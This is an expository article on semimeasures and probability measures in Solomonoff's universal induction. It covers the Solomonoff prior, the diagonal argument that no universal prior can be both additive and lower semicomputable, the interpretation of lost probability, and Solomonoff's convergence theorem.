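# Semimeasures and probability measures in universal induction

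## What a semimeasure is and how it differs from a probability measure

A semimeasure assigns probabilities to sequences of symbols, but some of the probability can be lost as the sequence grows. The probabilities of the possible next symbols may add up to less than one, whereas under an ordinary probability measure they always add up to one. The concept belongs to algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that studies data through the computer programs that generate it. Its main use is in universal induction, a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964).

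In universal induction, a predictor sees the symbols of a sequence one at a time and assigns probabilities to the next one. Solomonoff proposed considering every computer program that could have produced the symbols so far, giving shorter programs more weight, and adding up the weights of the programs that print each possible next symbol. Some programs, however, print a few symbols and then run forever without printing another, so their weight is missing from the sum. Researchers disagree about what this missing weight means.

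### Probabilities for prefixes

A string is a finite row of symbols from a finite alphabet, usually just 0 and 1. The empty string is written ε, the length of a string x is ℓ(x), and xa is x with the symbol a added at the end. A string is a prefix of any longer string or infinite sequence that begins with it.

The probabilities of individual infinite sequences are not enough to define a probability measure, because they can all be zero, as they are when someone tosses a fair coin forever. Probability theorists therefore start from sets of sequences. The cylinder set of a finite string x is the set of all infinite sequences that begin with x, and μ(x) is short for the probability of that set. So μ(01) is the probability that the sequence starts with 0 and then 1, whatever comes later, not the probability of getting 01 and nothing more.

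For the binary alphabet, Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, a philosophical examination of the theory, gives the two conditions that make μ a probability measure:

μ(ε) = 1

μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x), for every string x

The first condition holds because every sequence begins with the empty string. The second holds because every infinite sequence that begins with x continues with either 0 or 1, but not both. By Carathéodory's extension theorem, a standard result of measure theory, prefix values that satisfy these conditions determine the probability of every more complicated event, such as "the sequence contains infinitely many ones".

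The simplest example is the uniform measure, λ(x) = 2^(−ℓ(x)), which describes flips of a fair coin, so each string of length three has probability 1/8. At the other extreme, a measure can describe a sequence with no randomness, such as 010101…, by giving probability 1 to each of its prefixes and 0 to every other string.

If μ(x) is above zero, the predicted probability that the symbol a follows the string x is μ(a|x) = μ(xa)/μ(x). The second condition guarantees that these conditional probabilities sum to one.

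### Letting probability go missing

A semimeasure ν keeps the first condition and weakens the second to an inequality:

ν(ε) = 1

ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x), for every string x

With a larger alphabet, the left-hand side is the sum of ν(xa) over all symbols a. The gap between the two sides is the semimeasure loss at x:

L(x) = ν(x) − Σ ν(xa), summing over all symbols a

Dividing the loss by ν(x) gives the conditional loss, the fraction of ν(x) not assigned to any one-symbol extension of x. It equals one minus the sum of the next-symbol probabilities. Every probability measure is a semimeasure whose loss is zero at every string.

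Definitions vary slightly. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, a study of a theoretical agent built on universal induction, Leike and Hutter (2015) allow ν(ε) to be less than 1. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call a function defined only on strings a "pre-semimeasure" and reserve "semimeasure" for a function defined on all events. Most of the literature doesn't make this distinction.

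For example, let ν start as a fair coin, with ν(0) = ν(1) = 1/2. If the first bit is 0, ν continues as a fair coin, so ν(00) = ν(01) = 1/4. If the first bit is 1, half of the probability is lost at the next step, so ν(10) = ν(11) = 1/8, and ν is a fair coin from then on. The loss at the string 1 is therefore 1/2 − 1/8 − 1/8 = 1/4, and the conditional loss there is 1/2. The loss at every other string is zero.

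Scaling a probability measure down by a constant gives a semimeasure, but this defect is much milder than a prefix having more value than its one-symbol extensions together. For example, half of the uniform measure gives each string x the value ½ · 2^(−ℓ(x)). Its total is 1/2 instead of 1, but each prefix still has exactly the value of its one-symbol extensions together. Multiplying everything by 2 makes it a probability measure. Its predictions already match those of the uniform measure, since the factor ½ cancels when one divides the value of xa by the value of x. Leike and Hutter mention a case of this kind in universal induction, a variant of Solomonoff's prior that counts only the programs with infinite output and is "a measure except for a constant factor".

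Multiplying ν by a constant cannot turn the small example into a probability measure. A constant c changes the value at the string 1 from 1/2 to c/2 and the combined value of its extensions from 1/4 to c/4, so the first is still twice the second. In a probability measure they would be equal. A constant factor leaves every such ratio unchanged, so any repair has to use different factors for different strings.

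The inequality can also be explained through gambling. Suppose a player with one unit of money bets on the tosses of a fair coin, and a winning bet pays double. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009), a history of the field, explains that dividing a probability measure by the uniform measure gives the player's capital after each string of tosses, under some betting strategy. The capital before a toss is the average of the two possible capitals after it, which is the definition of a martingale. Dividing a semimeasure by the uniform measure gives a supermartingale, in which the capital before the toss may exceed that average because the player may throw money away between bets. In the small example, the player still has one unit after a first toss of 1, since (1/2)/(1/2) = 1. After the next toss, the player has half a unit however the coin lands, since (1/8)/(1/4) = 1/2, so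 the player has thrown away the other half.

### Computable, approximable from below, approximable at all

Semimeasures earn their place in the theory through computability, and the theory needs three grades of it.

A function is computable if some algorithm, given an input and a margin of error, returns a fraction within that margin of the true value. The uniform measure is computable because an algorithm can calculate its value, 2^(−ℓ(x)), for any string x.

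A function is lower semicomputable if some algorithm produces, for each input, an endless list of estimates that never fall and that converge to the true value. The algorithm need not provide any bound on how far the current estimate still has to rise. For example, the function that gives 1 to every program that eventually halts and 0 to every program that runs forever is lower semicomputable. An algorithm can approximate it by running the program one step at a time, giving 0 as its estimate until the program halts and 1 from then on. The estimate never falls and ends up correct, but we cannot tell from an estimate of 0 whether the program will ever halt. The function is not computable, because Turing proved that no algorithm decides the halting problem.

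A function is limit computable if some algorithm produces estimates that converge to the true value but may move both up and down. The error at each stage is again unknown. For example, consider the function that assigns a pair of programs the value 1 if the first halts and the second does not, and 0 otherwise. An algorithm can start with the answer 0, change it to 1 if the first program halts while the second is still running, and change it back to 0 if the second halts later. The answer changes at most twice, but in general we can't tell at a given stage whether it will change again. Leike and Hutter compare such a procedure to an "anytime algorithm", which can be stopped at any time to give a preliminary answer. That answer will be close to the truth if the algorithm has run for long enough, but nobody knows how long that is.

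Everything computable is lower semicomputable, and everything lower semicomputable is limit computable. The two examples just given show that neither implication runs backwards.

### Solomonoff's prior

Solomonoff based the prior probability of a sequence on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal computer print it. His 1964 paper was a sketch of the theory, and he wrote in the abstract that "Few rigorous results are presented." The rigorous version came from Moscow, where Leonid Levin was a student of Andrei Kolmogorov. In *The Complexity of Finite Objects and the Development of the Concepts of Information and Randomness*, Zvonkin and Levin (1970) defined semi-computable measures, which are now called lower semicomputable semimeasures.

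The construction uses a monotone machine, which is a computer with an input tape and an output tape that it reads and writes, respectively, in one direction only, and a work tape for its calculations. It cannot erase a symbol it has printed, so if it has printed 011 after reading some input, its output will begin with 011 whatever input follows.

Now feed the machine with fair coin flips. Its output is random, and one can ask for the probability that the output begins with x. A machine that simply copies its input produces the uniform measure. Other machines produce other distributions. A universal monotone machine U first reads a code number for some monotone machine and then imitates that machine on the rest of the input. The Solomonoff prior M(x) is the probability that U, running on coin flips, prints a string or sequence that begins with x:

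M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summing over all minimal inputs p for x

An input p is minimal for x if U prints something beginning with x after reading p, but not after reading any shorter initial part of p. Summing only over minimal inputs avoids double counting, because every extension of an input that produces x also produces x. Short inputs dominate the sum because a particular sequence of five coin flips is far more likely than a particular sequence of fifty, so the theory favours simple explanations.

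Because U can simulate any monotone machine, M includes every machine's output distribution, with less weight on machines that have longer code numbers. Zvonkin and Levin proved that the output distributions of such machines are exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures, and that M is the largest of them up to a constant factor. That is, for each lower semicomputable semimeasure ν there is a constant C such that C · M(x) is at least ν(x) for every string x. They also observed that no computable probability measure is largest in this sense among the computable measures, and gave this as one of their reasons for introducing the wider class.

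Approximating M(x) from below is straightforward in principle. We run U on all inputs for more and more steps and add 2^(−ℓ(p)) to the total each time we find a new minimal input p for x, so the total never decreases.

Prediction uses the conditional M(a|x) = M(xa)/M(x), which is harder to approximate than M itself. As the approximations to the numerator and denominator rise, their quotient can rise or fall. The conditional is limit computable, but Leike and Hutter report that it is not lower semicomputable. Sterkenburg has a short proof, which uses the fact that Solomonoff's predictions converge to the right answers on every computable sequence. Suppose an algorithm could approximate the conditional from below. We could then build a sequence by writing ones until the algorithm establishes that the next symbol is a 1 with probability above one half, writing a 0, and repeating these two steps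 forever. Each run of ones must end, because otherwise the sequence would continue with ones forever, which is computable, and the predictions would converge on it. The resulting sequence is computable because an algorithm generates it. Yet the predictions put more than one half on the wrong symbol infinitely often, so they do not converge on this sequence, and the supposed algorithm cannot exist.

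M loses probability because on some inputs U prints x and then nothing more, no matter how many more coin flips follow. These inputs count towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1). Solomonoff's *The probability of "undefined" (non-converging) output in generating the universal probability distribution* (2008) describes predicting the next symbol as an experiment in which one finds an input that makes the machine print x, continues it with random bits, and waits for a 0 or a 1. The conditional loss of M at x is the probability that neither ever comes. It is above zero for every x, because some program prints x and then falls into an endless loop.

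Another prior named after Solomonoff is easily confused with M because it also adds up to less than one. This discrete prior applies to finished strings. Alex_Altair (2022), in an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, describes it as the probability that a universal machine fed random bits prints exactly the string y and halts. Each program p that does so contributes 2^(−ℓ(p)), as before. In the discrete prior, the strings 0 and 01 are mutually exclusive outcomes, whereas for M the string 01 is one way a sequence beginning with 0 can continue. The discrete prior's total over all strings is the probability that the machine halts, which is less than one because some programs never halt. Dividing by this probability would remove the shortfall, although no algorithm computes it. The discrete prior therefore resembles the unscaled measure from earlier, with a single overall shortfall, whereas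 M has a separate loss at each string.

### Adding the sequences that stop

Until now all outcomes have been infinite sequences, so the loss at x belongs to no outcome. If we also allow finite strings as outcomes, then after x the sequence can continue with a 0, continue with a 1, or end. The loss at x can then be the probability that the sequence ends there.

Wyeth and Hutter turned this thought into a theorem. Let ν be a semimeasure with ν(ε) = 1. Then there is exactly one probability measure P, defined on finite strings and infinite sequences together, under which the probability of an outcome that begins with x is ν(x) for every x. Here an outcome that begins with x may be x itself, a longer finite string or an infinite sequence. And for every x,

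P(x) = L(x)

where P(x) is now the probability of getting x and nothing more.

An outcome that begins with x either is x or begins with exactly one of the strings xa. If outcomes beginning with x are to have total probability ν(x), and those beginning with xa total probability ν(xa), then x itself must have the remaining probability, L(x), so there is at most one such measure. To show that one exists, we add an end marker to the alphabet and represent each finite string by the string followed by end markers forever. We give x followed by one or more markers the value L(x). The value of every prefix then equals the sum of the values of its one-symbol extensions, so the conditions for an ordinary probability measure hold over the larger alphabet, and the standard extension theorem shows that the measure exists.

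Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the result with the semimeasure that gives the empty string the value 1 and every other binary string x the value 2^(−ℓ(x)−1). A machine can generate this semimeasure by reading one coin flip, then copying all further flips to the output if the first was 0 and outputting nothing if it was 1. The strings 0 and 1 each have the value 1/4, so the loss at the empty string is 1 − 1/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. At any longer string x the loss is zero, because each of its two one-symbol extensions has the value 2^(−ℓ(x)−2), half the value of x. So P puts probability 1/2 on the empty string and spreads the other 1/2 evenly over the infinite sequences. Once one symbol has appeared, each later symbol is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2.

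In this example all the loss occurs at once, but a semimeasure can also lose probability at every step. Let ν(x) = 3^(−ℓ(x)), still with two symbols. At each step 0 and 1 get a third each and the remaining third is lost, so the loss at x is 3^(−ℓ(x)−1). The 2^n strings of length n together have probability (1/3)(2/3)^n under P. Summed over all n, these probabilities equal 1, so under P the sequence is finite with probability one.

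The idea behind the theorem is as old as semimeasures. The measures of Zvonkin and Levin were already defined on finite and infinite sequences together, since a machine with random input can produce either, and *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* gives the gap at x as the probability of the finite string x. Wyeth and Hutter add a careful treatment of all events and warn that, although P is unique, the semimeasure as a function on sets of infinite sequences is not. In their example, the set of sequences that begin with 00 or 11 gets 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, but one could raise that value to 0.3, leave the value of every prefix unchanged, and still have a semimeasure. Their extension is the only one consistent with the interpretation that sequences may terminate.

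That picture is an assumption of the theorem, not a result. The proof works for any semimeasure, whatever the cause of the loss. Sterkenburg regards semimeasures as primarily a formal necessity, required to get a class of hypotheses that has a universal member. He asks why, if a sequence really can end, one should not encode the ending in the sequence like any other event. One can try this by giving the universal machine an end marker to print. But some programs will then print x and nothing more, not even the marker, so the new prior loses probability as well. This new loss cannot be the chance of an ending, because the marker already covers that. Wyeth and Hutter themselves hold that the loss may reflect only a failure of some hypotheses to predict any further, while the sequence goes on. The mathematics permits a consistent account in which sequences stop with probability L(x), but it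 does not show that this is the right way to interpret the loss.

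## Why a universal prior cannot be a probability measure

M loses probability only through programs that stop printing. No algorithm can pick out those programs, so we cannot exclude them. If a prior loses no probability, however it is constructed, then either it misses some computable hypothesis or no algorithm can approximate it from below.

### A mixture of three programs

Consider a mixture of just three programs, each with weight 1/3. Program A prints 1s forever. Program B prints 010101… forever. Program C prints 11 and then goes into an endless loop. The mixture's value at a string x, written ξ(x), is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x, so

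ξ(1) = 2/3, ξ(11) = 2/3, ξ(111) = 1/3, ξ(110) = 0

Suppose the first two symbols are 11. Program B was wrong about the first symbol, so only A and C remain, with equal weights. The mixture gives probability (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2 to another 1 and probability 0 to a 0. The other 1/2 is missing because it belongs to C, which makes no prediction for the third symbol. If the third symbol is 1, only A remains, and the mixture gives probability 1 to a 1 at every later step. The loss is 1/3 at the string 11 and zero at every other string.

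We could repair this mixture by deleting C, but only because we know that C loops. In general, we can't tell which programs to delete. Take any program q and write a new program that prints 11, then runs q without printing anything, and prints 1s forever if q halts. The new program's output is infinite exactly when q halts, so an algorithm that could tell whether any given program has infinite output would decide the halting problem, which is impossible. For this reason, Wyeth and Hutter say, we have to accept every lower semicomputable semimeasure as a predictor, including the ones that lose probability.

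The proof below shows that no programming language can both guarantee that every program goes on printing and express every computable probability measure. We therefore can't avoid having to sort programs by switching to a restricted language.

### The diagonal proof

We want a universal prior to dominate every hypothesis in its class, as M dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure. A prior dominates a hypothesis ν if, for some fixed c > 0, its value at every string x is at least c · ν(x). This limits how much worse the prior's predictions can be than those of ν. A predictor's log loss on a sequence is the sum of −log₂ of the probability it gave to each symbol that came next. Sterkenburg shows that a mixture's log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in it by at most log₂(1/c), where c is the hypothesis's weight. With a weight of 1/1024, the mixture's loss is at most ten bits higher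 than the hypothesis's, on any sequence of any length.

Suppose that μ is a lower semicomputable probability measure that dominates every computable probability measure. We can derive a contradiction.

The assumption that μ is a probability measure gives us more computing power than we might expect. Under a probability measure, the values of all strings of the same length add up to one, so

μ(x) = 1 − Σ μ(y), summing over all other strings y of the same length as x

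An algorithm that approximates μ from below gives us a lower bound on each μ(y). Hutter (2005) points out in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* that we get an upper bound on μ(x) if we subtract the lower bounds for the other strings of the same length from one. For example, if the lower bounds for 00, 01, 10 and 11 have all reached 0.24, then μ(00) lies between 0.24 and 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. The two bounds come as close together as we like if we run the algorithm for long enough, so μ is computable, not just lower semicomputable.

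The subtraction fails for a semimeasure, because the values of the strings of a given length add up to less than one, by an amount we don't know. In the mixture of three programs, the values of the strings of length three add up to 2/3. Subtracting the values of the other strings from one gives an upper bound of 2/3 for the string 111, whose true value is 1/3, and further computation doesn't improve the bound.

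We can use the computability of μ against it. We write a sequence z one bit at a time, always choosing a bit to which μ gives probability at most 1/2. There is always such a bit, because the two probabilities add up to one. Each step at least halves the value, so

μ(z₁z₂…zₙ) ≤ 2^(−n)

An algorithm generates z, so the probability measure that assigns 1 to every prefix of z is computable. If μ dominated this measure, its value on the prefixes of z would never fall below some constant c > 0. But μ assigns at most 2^-n to the first n bits of z, so its value eventually falls below any such c. For c = 1/1000, this happens by the tenth bit, where μ is at most 1/1024. Therefore, μ does not dominate every computable measure.

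Take Laplace's rule of succession, which predicts a 1 with probability (k+1)/(n+2) after k ones in n bits. At each step, we write the bit that the rule makes less likely, or a 0 if the two are tied. The bits are equally likely at the start, so we write a 0. The rule then gives a 1 a probability of only 1/3, so we write a 1. This makes the two bits equally likely again, and repeating the process produces 010101…. The pattern is simple, but Laplace's rule never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2.

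An algorithm that knows the probability of a bit only to within some margin of error can't always decide whether it is at most 1/2. If the true value is exactly 1/2, the algorithm could shrink the margin forever without deciding. Hutter avoids this by using approximate values. We compute both next-bit probabilities to within, say, 0.1 and write the bit with the smaller estimate. Its true probability is then at most 0.6, and 0.6^n goes to zero, as 2^(−n) does.

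The proof also shows that no programming language can include a program for every computable probability measure and exclude all other programs. If such a language existed, we could list its programs and mix their measures with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The mixture would be computable, because the terms after the nth add up to at most 2^(−n) and we could ignore them for large enough n. It would also dominate every computable measure, which we have just shown to be impossible. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) gives the lack of such a list as the reason Solomonoff induction widens its class of hypotheses to semimeasures.

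### Three demands that conflict

So no prior can meet all of these demands:

- Dominance: it dominates every computable probability measure.
- Lower semicomputability: an algorithm can approximate it from below.
- Additivity: its value at each string equals the sum of its values at the one-symbol extensions, with the value 1 for the empty string.

A prior can have any two of additivity, dominance and lower semicomputability. The uniform measure is additive and computable, but it doesn't dominate the hypothesis that every bit is 0. A mixture of all the computable measures, with weights that add up to one, is additive and dominant, but no algorithm approximates it from below. The same is true of M after Solomonoff's normalisation. Without normalisation, M is dominant and lower semicomputable, but not additive.

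Giving up additivity doesn't make a universal prior computable. The construction of z also works on a computable semimeasure, since two probabilities that add up to at most one can't both exceed 1/2. Leike and Hutter (2015) use this construction in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* to show that M is not computable. We allow missing probability because it blocks the subtraction that would otherwise turn an approximation from below into a full computation.

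We might also relax the computability requirement and enlarge the class of hypotheses with it, and Hutter worked through the combinations. No limit computable semimeasure dominates all limit computable probability measures, because we can repeat the diagonal proof one level higher with an oracle for the halting problem. Among the seven classes he compared, the lower semicomputable semimeasures are the largest that any limit computable prior can dominate. The choice of this class is therefore not arbitrary, although Hutter reports that Jürgen Schmidhuber found a larger natural class that a limit computable prior can also dominate.

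### How semimeasures escape the proof

Sterkenburg compares the move to semimeasures with a more familiar one in the theory of computation. Suppose an algorithm could list all the computable functions f₁, f₂, f₃, … that are defined for every whole number. Then the function g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be computable and defined for every whole number, but it would differ from every function on the list, which is a contradiction. The contradiction disappears if we allow functions that are undefined for some inputs. The function g can then be fₖ for some k, provided that fₖ(k) is undefined, since g(k) is then undefined too. A complete list must therefore include some functions that are undefined for some inputs.

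For priors, the list consists of all monotone machines, the one-way machines that define M. Every finite instruction table of the right form describes such a machine, so an algorithm can list them all without checking what any of them does. By Zvonkin and Levin's theorem, the output distributions of the listed machines are exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures.

To see why nothing is missing, we build a machine for any given semimeasure ν. Levin outlined the construction, and Sterkenburg (2015), in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability*, gives a detailed version. We assign inputs to output strings as our estimates of ν rise. When the estimate of ν(011) goes up, we take some inputs on which the machine has so far printed only 01 and make it print 011 on them. The inequality ν(010) + ν(011) ≤ ν(01) guarantees that the inputs assigned to 01 have enough total probability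 for both extensions in the long run. If we never reassign some of these inputs to an extension, the machine prints 01 on them and nothing more, and their total probability is the loss of ν at 01.

Given the list ν₁, ν₂, ν₃, …, the universal mixture is

ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ νᵢ(x), summing over all i

where the weights wᵢ are positive and add up to at most one, for example 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. To approximate ξ(x) from below, an algorithm takes the first k semimeasures on the list, runs the approximation of each for k steps, and adds up the weighted estimates. As k grows, the estimates rise and new terms join the sum, so the total never falls. The mixture is a semimeasure because each part satisfies the inequality at every string. And it dominates every νᵢ, with the constant wᵢ, because the other terms in the sum can't be negative. Since the computable probability measures are all on the list, it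 dominates them too. The mixture is even on the list itself, whereas the mixture of all computable measures is not computable and so falls outside its own class.

We can also run the diagonal construction on M. After every string, at least one next bit has probability at most 1/2, and choosing such a bit each time gives a sequence whose first n bits have a value of at most 2^(−n) under M. This sequence can't be computable, because M dominates the hypothesis that predicts any given computable sequence with certainty, which keeps M's values on that sequence's prefixes above a positive constant. An algorithm computing the diagonal sequence would have to establish that some probability is at most 1/2, but approximations from below give only lower bounds.

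A halting oracle would make the construction possible and M's predictions computable. But algorithms with access to the oracle can express more hypotheses, and none of these algorithms can compute the predictions of a prior that dominates all those hypotheses. Kusum notes that this happens with every deterministic oracle, although a reflective oracle, which answers some questions at random, avoids it.

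### The loss at every string

M loses some probability at every string, and we can bound this loss from below using Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer print x and halt, where no program may be the beginning of another. A string of a million zeros has a low K because a short program can print it. Most results of a million coin flips have a K of about a million or more, because there are far fewer short programs than possible results.

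Some instruction of a fixed length s makes the universal monotone machine decode the program that follows, print the result and then print nothing more. If the shortest program for x follows this instruction, we have an input of length s + K(x) on which the machine prints x and stops. Coin flips produce this input with probability 2^(−s−K(x)), so

L(x) ≥ 2^(−s) · 2^(−K(x))

where L(x) is the loss at x. The constant 2^(−s) is the same for every x.

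For a long random string the right-hand side is minute, but so is M(x), and what matters to a predictor is the fraction of M(x) that goes missing. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, bound this fraction with a neat variation. Let n be the length of x. Take an instruction to stop after a given number of symbols, add the shortest program for the number n, and then add any input p on which the machine prints something that begins with x. On the combined input, the machine does what it would have done on p, but it stops after n symbols, so it prints exactly x. This works for every p that contributes to M(x), and it lengthens each of them by the same number of bits. The inputs that stop at x therefore have a total probability of at least c · 2^(−K(n)) · M(x), for some constant c, and the conditional loss is at least

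c · 2^(−K(n))

This bound depends only on the length of the string, not on its contents, and it falls slowly as the length n grows. We can describe n by writing each of its binary digits twice and ending with 01, which takes about 2 log₂ n bits, so the conditional loss at length n is at least some constant divided by n². The bound is much higher at lengths with an unusually short description, such as 2^100, than at most nearby lengths, because it takes fewer bits to tell a program to stop there.

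### Which priors count as universal

We have met the machine definition of a universal prior, M, and the mixture definition, ξ. A third definition uses dominance alone. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) takes M to be any lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates all the others. For a long time researchers knew only that M and ξ agree up to constant factors. Wood and colleagues proved that the machine and mixture definitions give exactly the same set of priors, apart from a technicality about the empty string, while the definition by dominance gives a strictly larger set.

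Every input on which the universal machine prints anything consists of the code number of some machine and an input for that machine. If we group these inputs by code number, we can write M as a mixture, or weighted sum, of the output distributions of all monotone machines, where a code number of length k has weight 2^(−k).

Going from a mixture to a machine is harder, because the weights need not be powers of two. But we can split any weight into powers of two and give the program several code numbers. In the mixture of three programs, each weight was 1/3 = 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, so each program needs a code of length two, one of length four, one of length six and so on. This amounts to flipping two coins and running A on 00, B on 01 and C on 10. On 11 we flip both again. Wood and colleagues use a general theorem about codes to show that suitable code numbers exist for any universal mixture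 with lower semicomputable weights.

The larger set contains priors that lose no probability at some strings. Wood and colleagues take a dominating semimeasure δ, halve its value on all strings of two or more bits, and set the values of the strings 0 and 1 to 1/2 each. The new semimeasure still dominates everything, with constants half as large, but its loss at the empty string is zero. It is therefore not a universal mixture, since those lose probability at every string. The same method can postpone all the loss to any fixed length n, with constants smaller by a factor of 2^n. It can't postpone the loss forever, because the result would be a measure that meets all three demands. So whether a prior in this set loses probability at a particular string depends on how it is built, but every such prior loses probability somewhere.

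The random bits fed to a universal machine need not come from a fair coin. In *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability*, Sterkenburg proves that any computable measure yields the same set of priors, provided it gives no single infinite sequence positive probability. A coin that lands heads two times out of three would do. This weakens a popular argument for the theory, that M favours simple explanations because a fair coin is more likely to produce a short program than a long one. The same prior can also be described in ways where probability doesn't depend on length like this. Sterkenburg later adds that the proofs of M's success use only its dominance, which does not depend on how we describe it. Wood and colleagues make a similar observation, and leave open whether the smaller set of priors has any advantage in prediction.

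### A further gap in finite time

Any actual calculation can run programs for only a finite time. This creates a second gap, which comes from programs that would print another symbol but haven't yet.

Suppose that program A in the mixture of three needs a thousand steps to print its third 1. If we stop after five hundred steps, A and C have both printed only 11. The approximate prior is then 2/3 at 11 and zero at both 110 and 111, so all of the next-symbol probability is missing. After a thousand steps, A's half of it returns, but C's half never does, because C loops forever. With more time, the part of the gap due to slow programs shrinks towards zero, leaving only the probability missing from the true prior. In general, no algorithm can compute how much of the current gap is due to slow programs and how much to looping ones.

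The approximation at any fixed time limit is also computable, so it can't be universal. The same is true if the time limit grows with the length of the data by some computable rule. For each such approximation, the diagonal construction produces a computable sequence that the approximation fails to learn.

### Is there a universal method at all?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the diagonal argument in 1963 as an objection to Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic. Sterkenburg condenses Putnam's case into two conditions: a universal method of prediction should be able to detect every computable pattern in the data, and it should itself be computable. The diagonal argument proves that no method can meet both conditions.

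Defenders of Solomonoff's theory can say that M keeps the spirit of both conditions, since it dominates a very large class to which it belongs. Sterkenburg objects that the predictions derived from M lack the weaker kind of computability that M has, and are only limit computable. He calls the predictors that come from semimeasures "semi-predictors". He argues that M's predictions can at most be called optimal among semi-predictors that come from lower semicomputable semimeasures, and he sees no reason to regard these as the possible methods of prediction. Anyone who uses such a method has to stop the approximation at some point and give a number. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, which isn't universal. If no computable rule does, it is hard to maintain that we could have used the method.

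Sterkenburg says that if we drop the second condition and value M only because its predictions converge to the right ones on every computable sequence, then the mixture of all computable measures achieves the same convergence with a more natural assumption about the data and no missing probability. He considers the suggestion that M is the best compromise between Putnam's conditions, and answers that one could equally say it fails both. He concludes that "there can be no universal prediction method". This follows directly from the proof if a method is something that a person or a machine can carry out. People who count an uncomputable rule as a method can reject the conclusion, but they then have to explain why they prefer M to the mixture of computable measures.

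One answer is that M is an ideal to approximate. Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that algorithmic probability could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard'" for induction. Leike and Hutter hold that such ideals show how to solve learning problems in theory, but that an ideal is useless unless a machine can approximate it. They therefore require any ideal to be at least limit computable, which M's predictions are.

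Sterkenburg doubts that the ideal gives much guidance. For any computable predictor, one can design a universal machine for which that predictor counts as an early approximation of M. If we fixed the machine in advance, coming close to M would be a real achievement for a predictor. But we can't use universality to choose the machine, because all of the candidates are universal. Sterkenburg also cites a dilemma that Neth posed in 2023. If we answer the objection that M is uncomputable by saying that we can use approximations, we can't also say that the choice of machine stops mattering in the long run, because two computable approximations need not converge to the same predictions.

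These objections weaken the case for M as practical advice more than the case for M as a benchmark. For a fixed machine, each computable predictor can beat M by at most a fixed number of bits of log loss on any sequence. This theorem holds whether or not anyone can run M, but it gives little help in choosing between two predictors that we can run. That choice requires assumptions about the data, and dominance over every computable measure adds none beyond computability.

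## How much the missing probability costs a predictor

M cannot assign the probability it loses at a step to the symbol that comes next. But if a computable probability measure μ generates the data, the expected total of M's conditional losses over an infinite sequence is finite. The upper bound on this total depends on K(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ. The bound follows from the same argument as Solomonoff's central theorem of 1978, that M's predictions converge to those of μ.

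### One budget for every kind of error

In the mixture of three programs, A prints 1s forever, B prints 010101… and C loops after printing 11. If the data are all 1s, the mixture assigns the successive 1s probabilities 2/3, 1, 1/2, 1, 1 and so on. Their product is 1/3, the weight of program A, and it can't fall lower because A's output always matches the data.

With natural logarithms, the log loss is the sum of −ln p over all steps, where p is the probability given to the symbol that came next. Here it is ln 3, or about 1.10. B's wrong prediction at the first step adds ln(3/2), or about 0.41, and C's lack of a prediction at the third step adds ln 2, or about 0.69. The losses from missing and misplaced probability therefore share one upper limit, which depends only on the weight of the true hypothesis.

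A similar bound holds for M. If a program of k bits generates the sequence, dominance limits M's total log loss to k ln 2 plus a constant. Hutter (2005), in *Sequential Predictions Based on Algorithmic Complexity*, applies the inequality 1 − p ≤ −ln p, where p is the probability M gives to the correct next symbol, so the sum of 1 − p over all steps has the same bound. This sum includes both the probability M puts on wrong symbols and the missing probability. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, give the bound in this form and stress that it holds without normalising M.

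### The convergence theorem

When μ involves chance, no predictor can give every next symbol a probability near one, and the best it can do is to match μ. Hutter states Solomonoff's theorem as

Σ E[ Σ (M(a|x) − μ(a|x))² ] ≤ K(μ) ln 2 + constant

The outer sum runs over all time steps and the inner sum over the symbols a. The string x is the data before each step, E is the expected value under μ, and the constant depends on the universal machine but not on μ.

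The proof starts from dominance, which means that M(x) is at least w · μ(x) for every string x, where w is 2^(−K(μ)) up to a constant factor. So ln(μ(x)/M(x)) is at most ln(1/w), which is K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant. Averaging this logarithm over all strings of length n, weighted by their probability under μ, gives the relative entropy of μ with respect to M, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. This relative entropy is therefore at most ln(1/w) for every n.

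Next, the chain rule splits this total into steps. Both μ(x) and M(x) are products of conditional probabilities, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum with one term per symbol. After data x, the expected value of the next term is

d(x) = Σ μ(a|x) ln( μ(a|x) / M(a|x) ), summing over all symbols a

The quantity d is the relative entropy of the two predictions for a single symbol, and its expected sum over all steps is at most ln(1/w).

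Pinsker's inequality implies that the relative entropy of two distributions is at least the sum of their squared differences, so a bound on relative entropy also bounds the squared error. For example, if μ gives 0 and 1 probability 1/2 each while M gives them 2/3 and 1/3, the relative entropy is about 0.059 and the sum of squares about 0.056. Applying the inequality at every step gives the theorem.

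Pinsker's inequality requires probabilities that sum to one, and M's don't. One remedy is to count "no symbol" as an extra outcome, with probability zero under μ and probability equal to the conditional loss under M. Because its probability under μ is zero, this outcome adds nothing to the relative entropy, so d(x) doesn't change and the inequality now applies. Milovanov (2020) uses a different remedy for binary data in *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences*. To bound the errors in predicting a 0, he adds all the missing probability to the prediction of a 1, which leaves the prediction of a 0 unchanged. Doing the reverse bounds the errors in predicting a 1.

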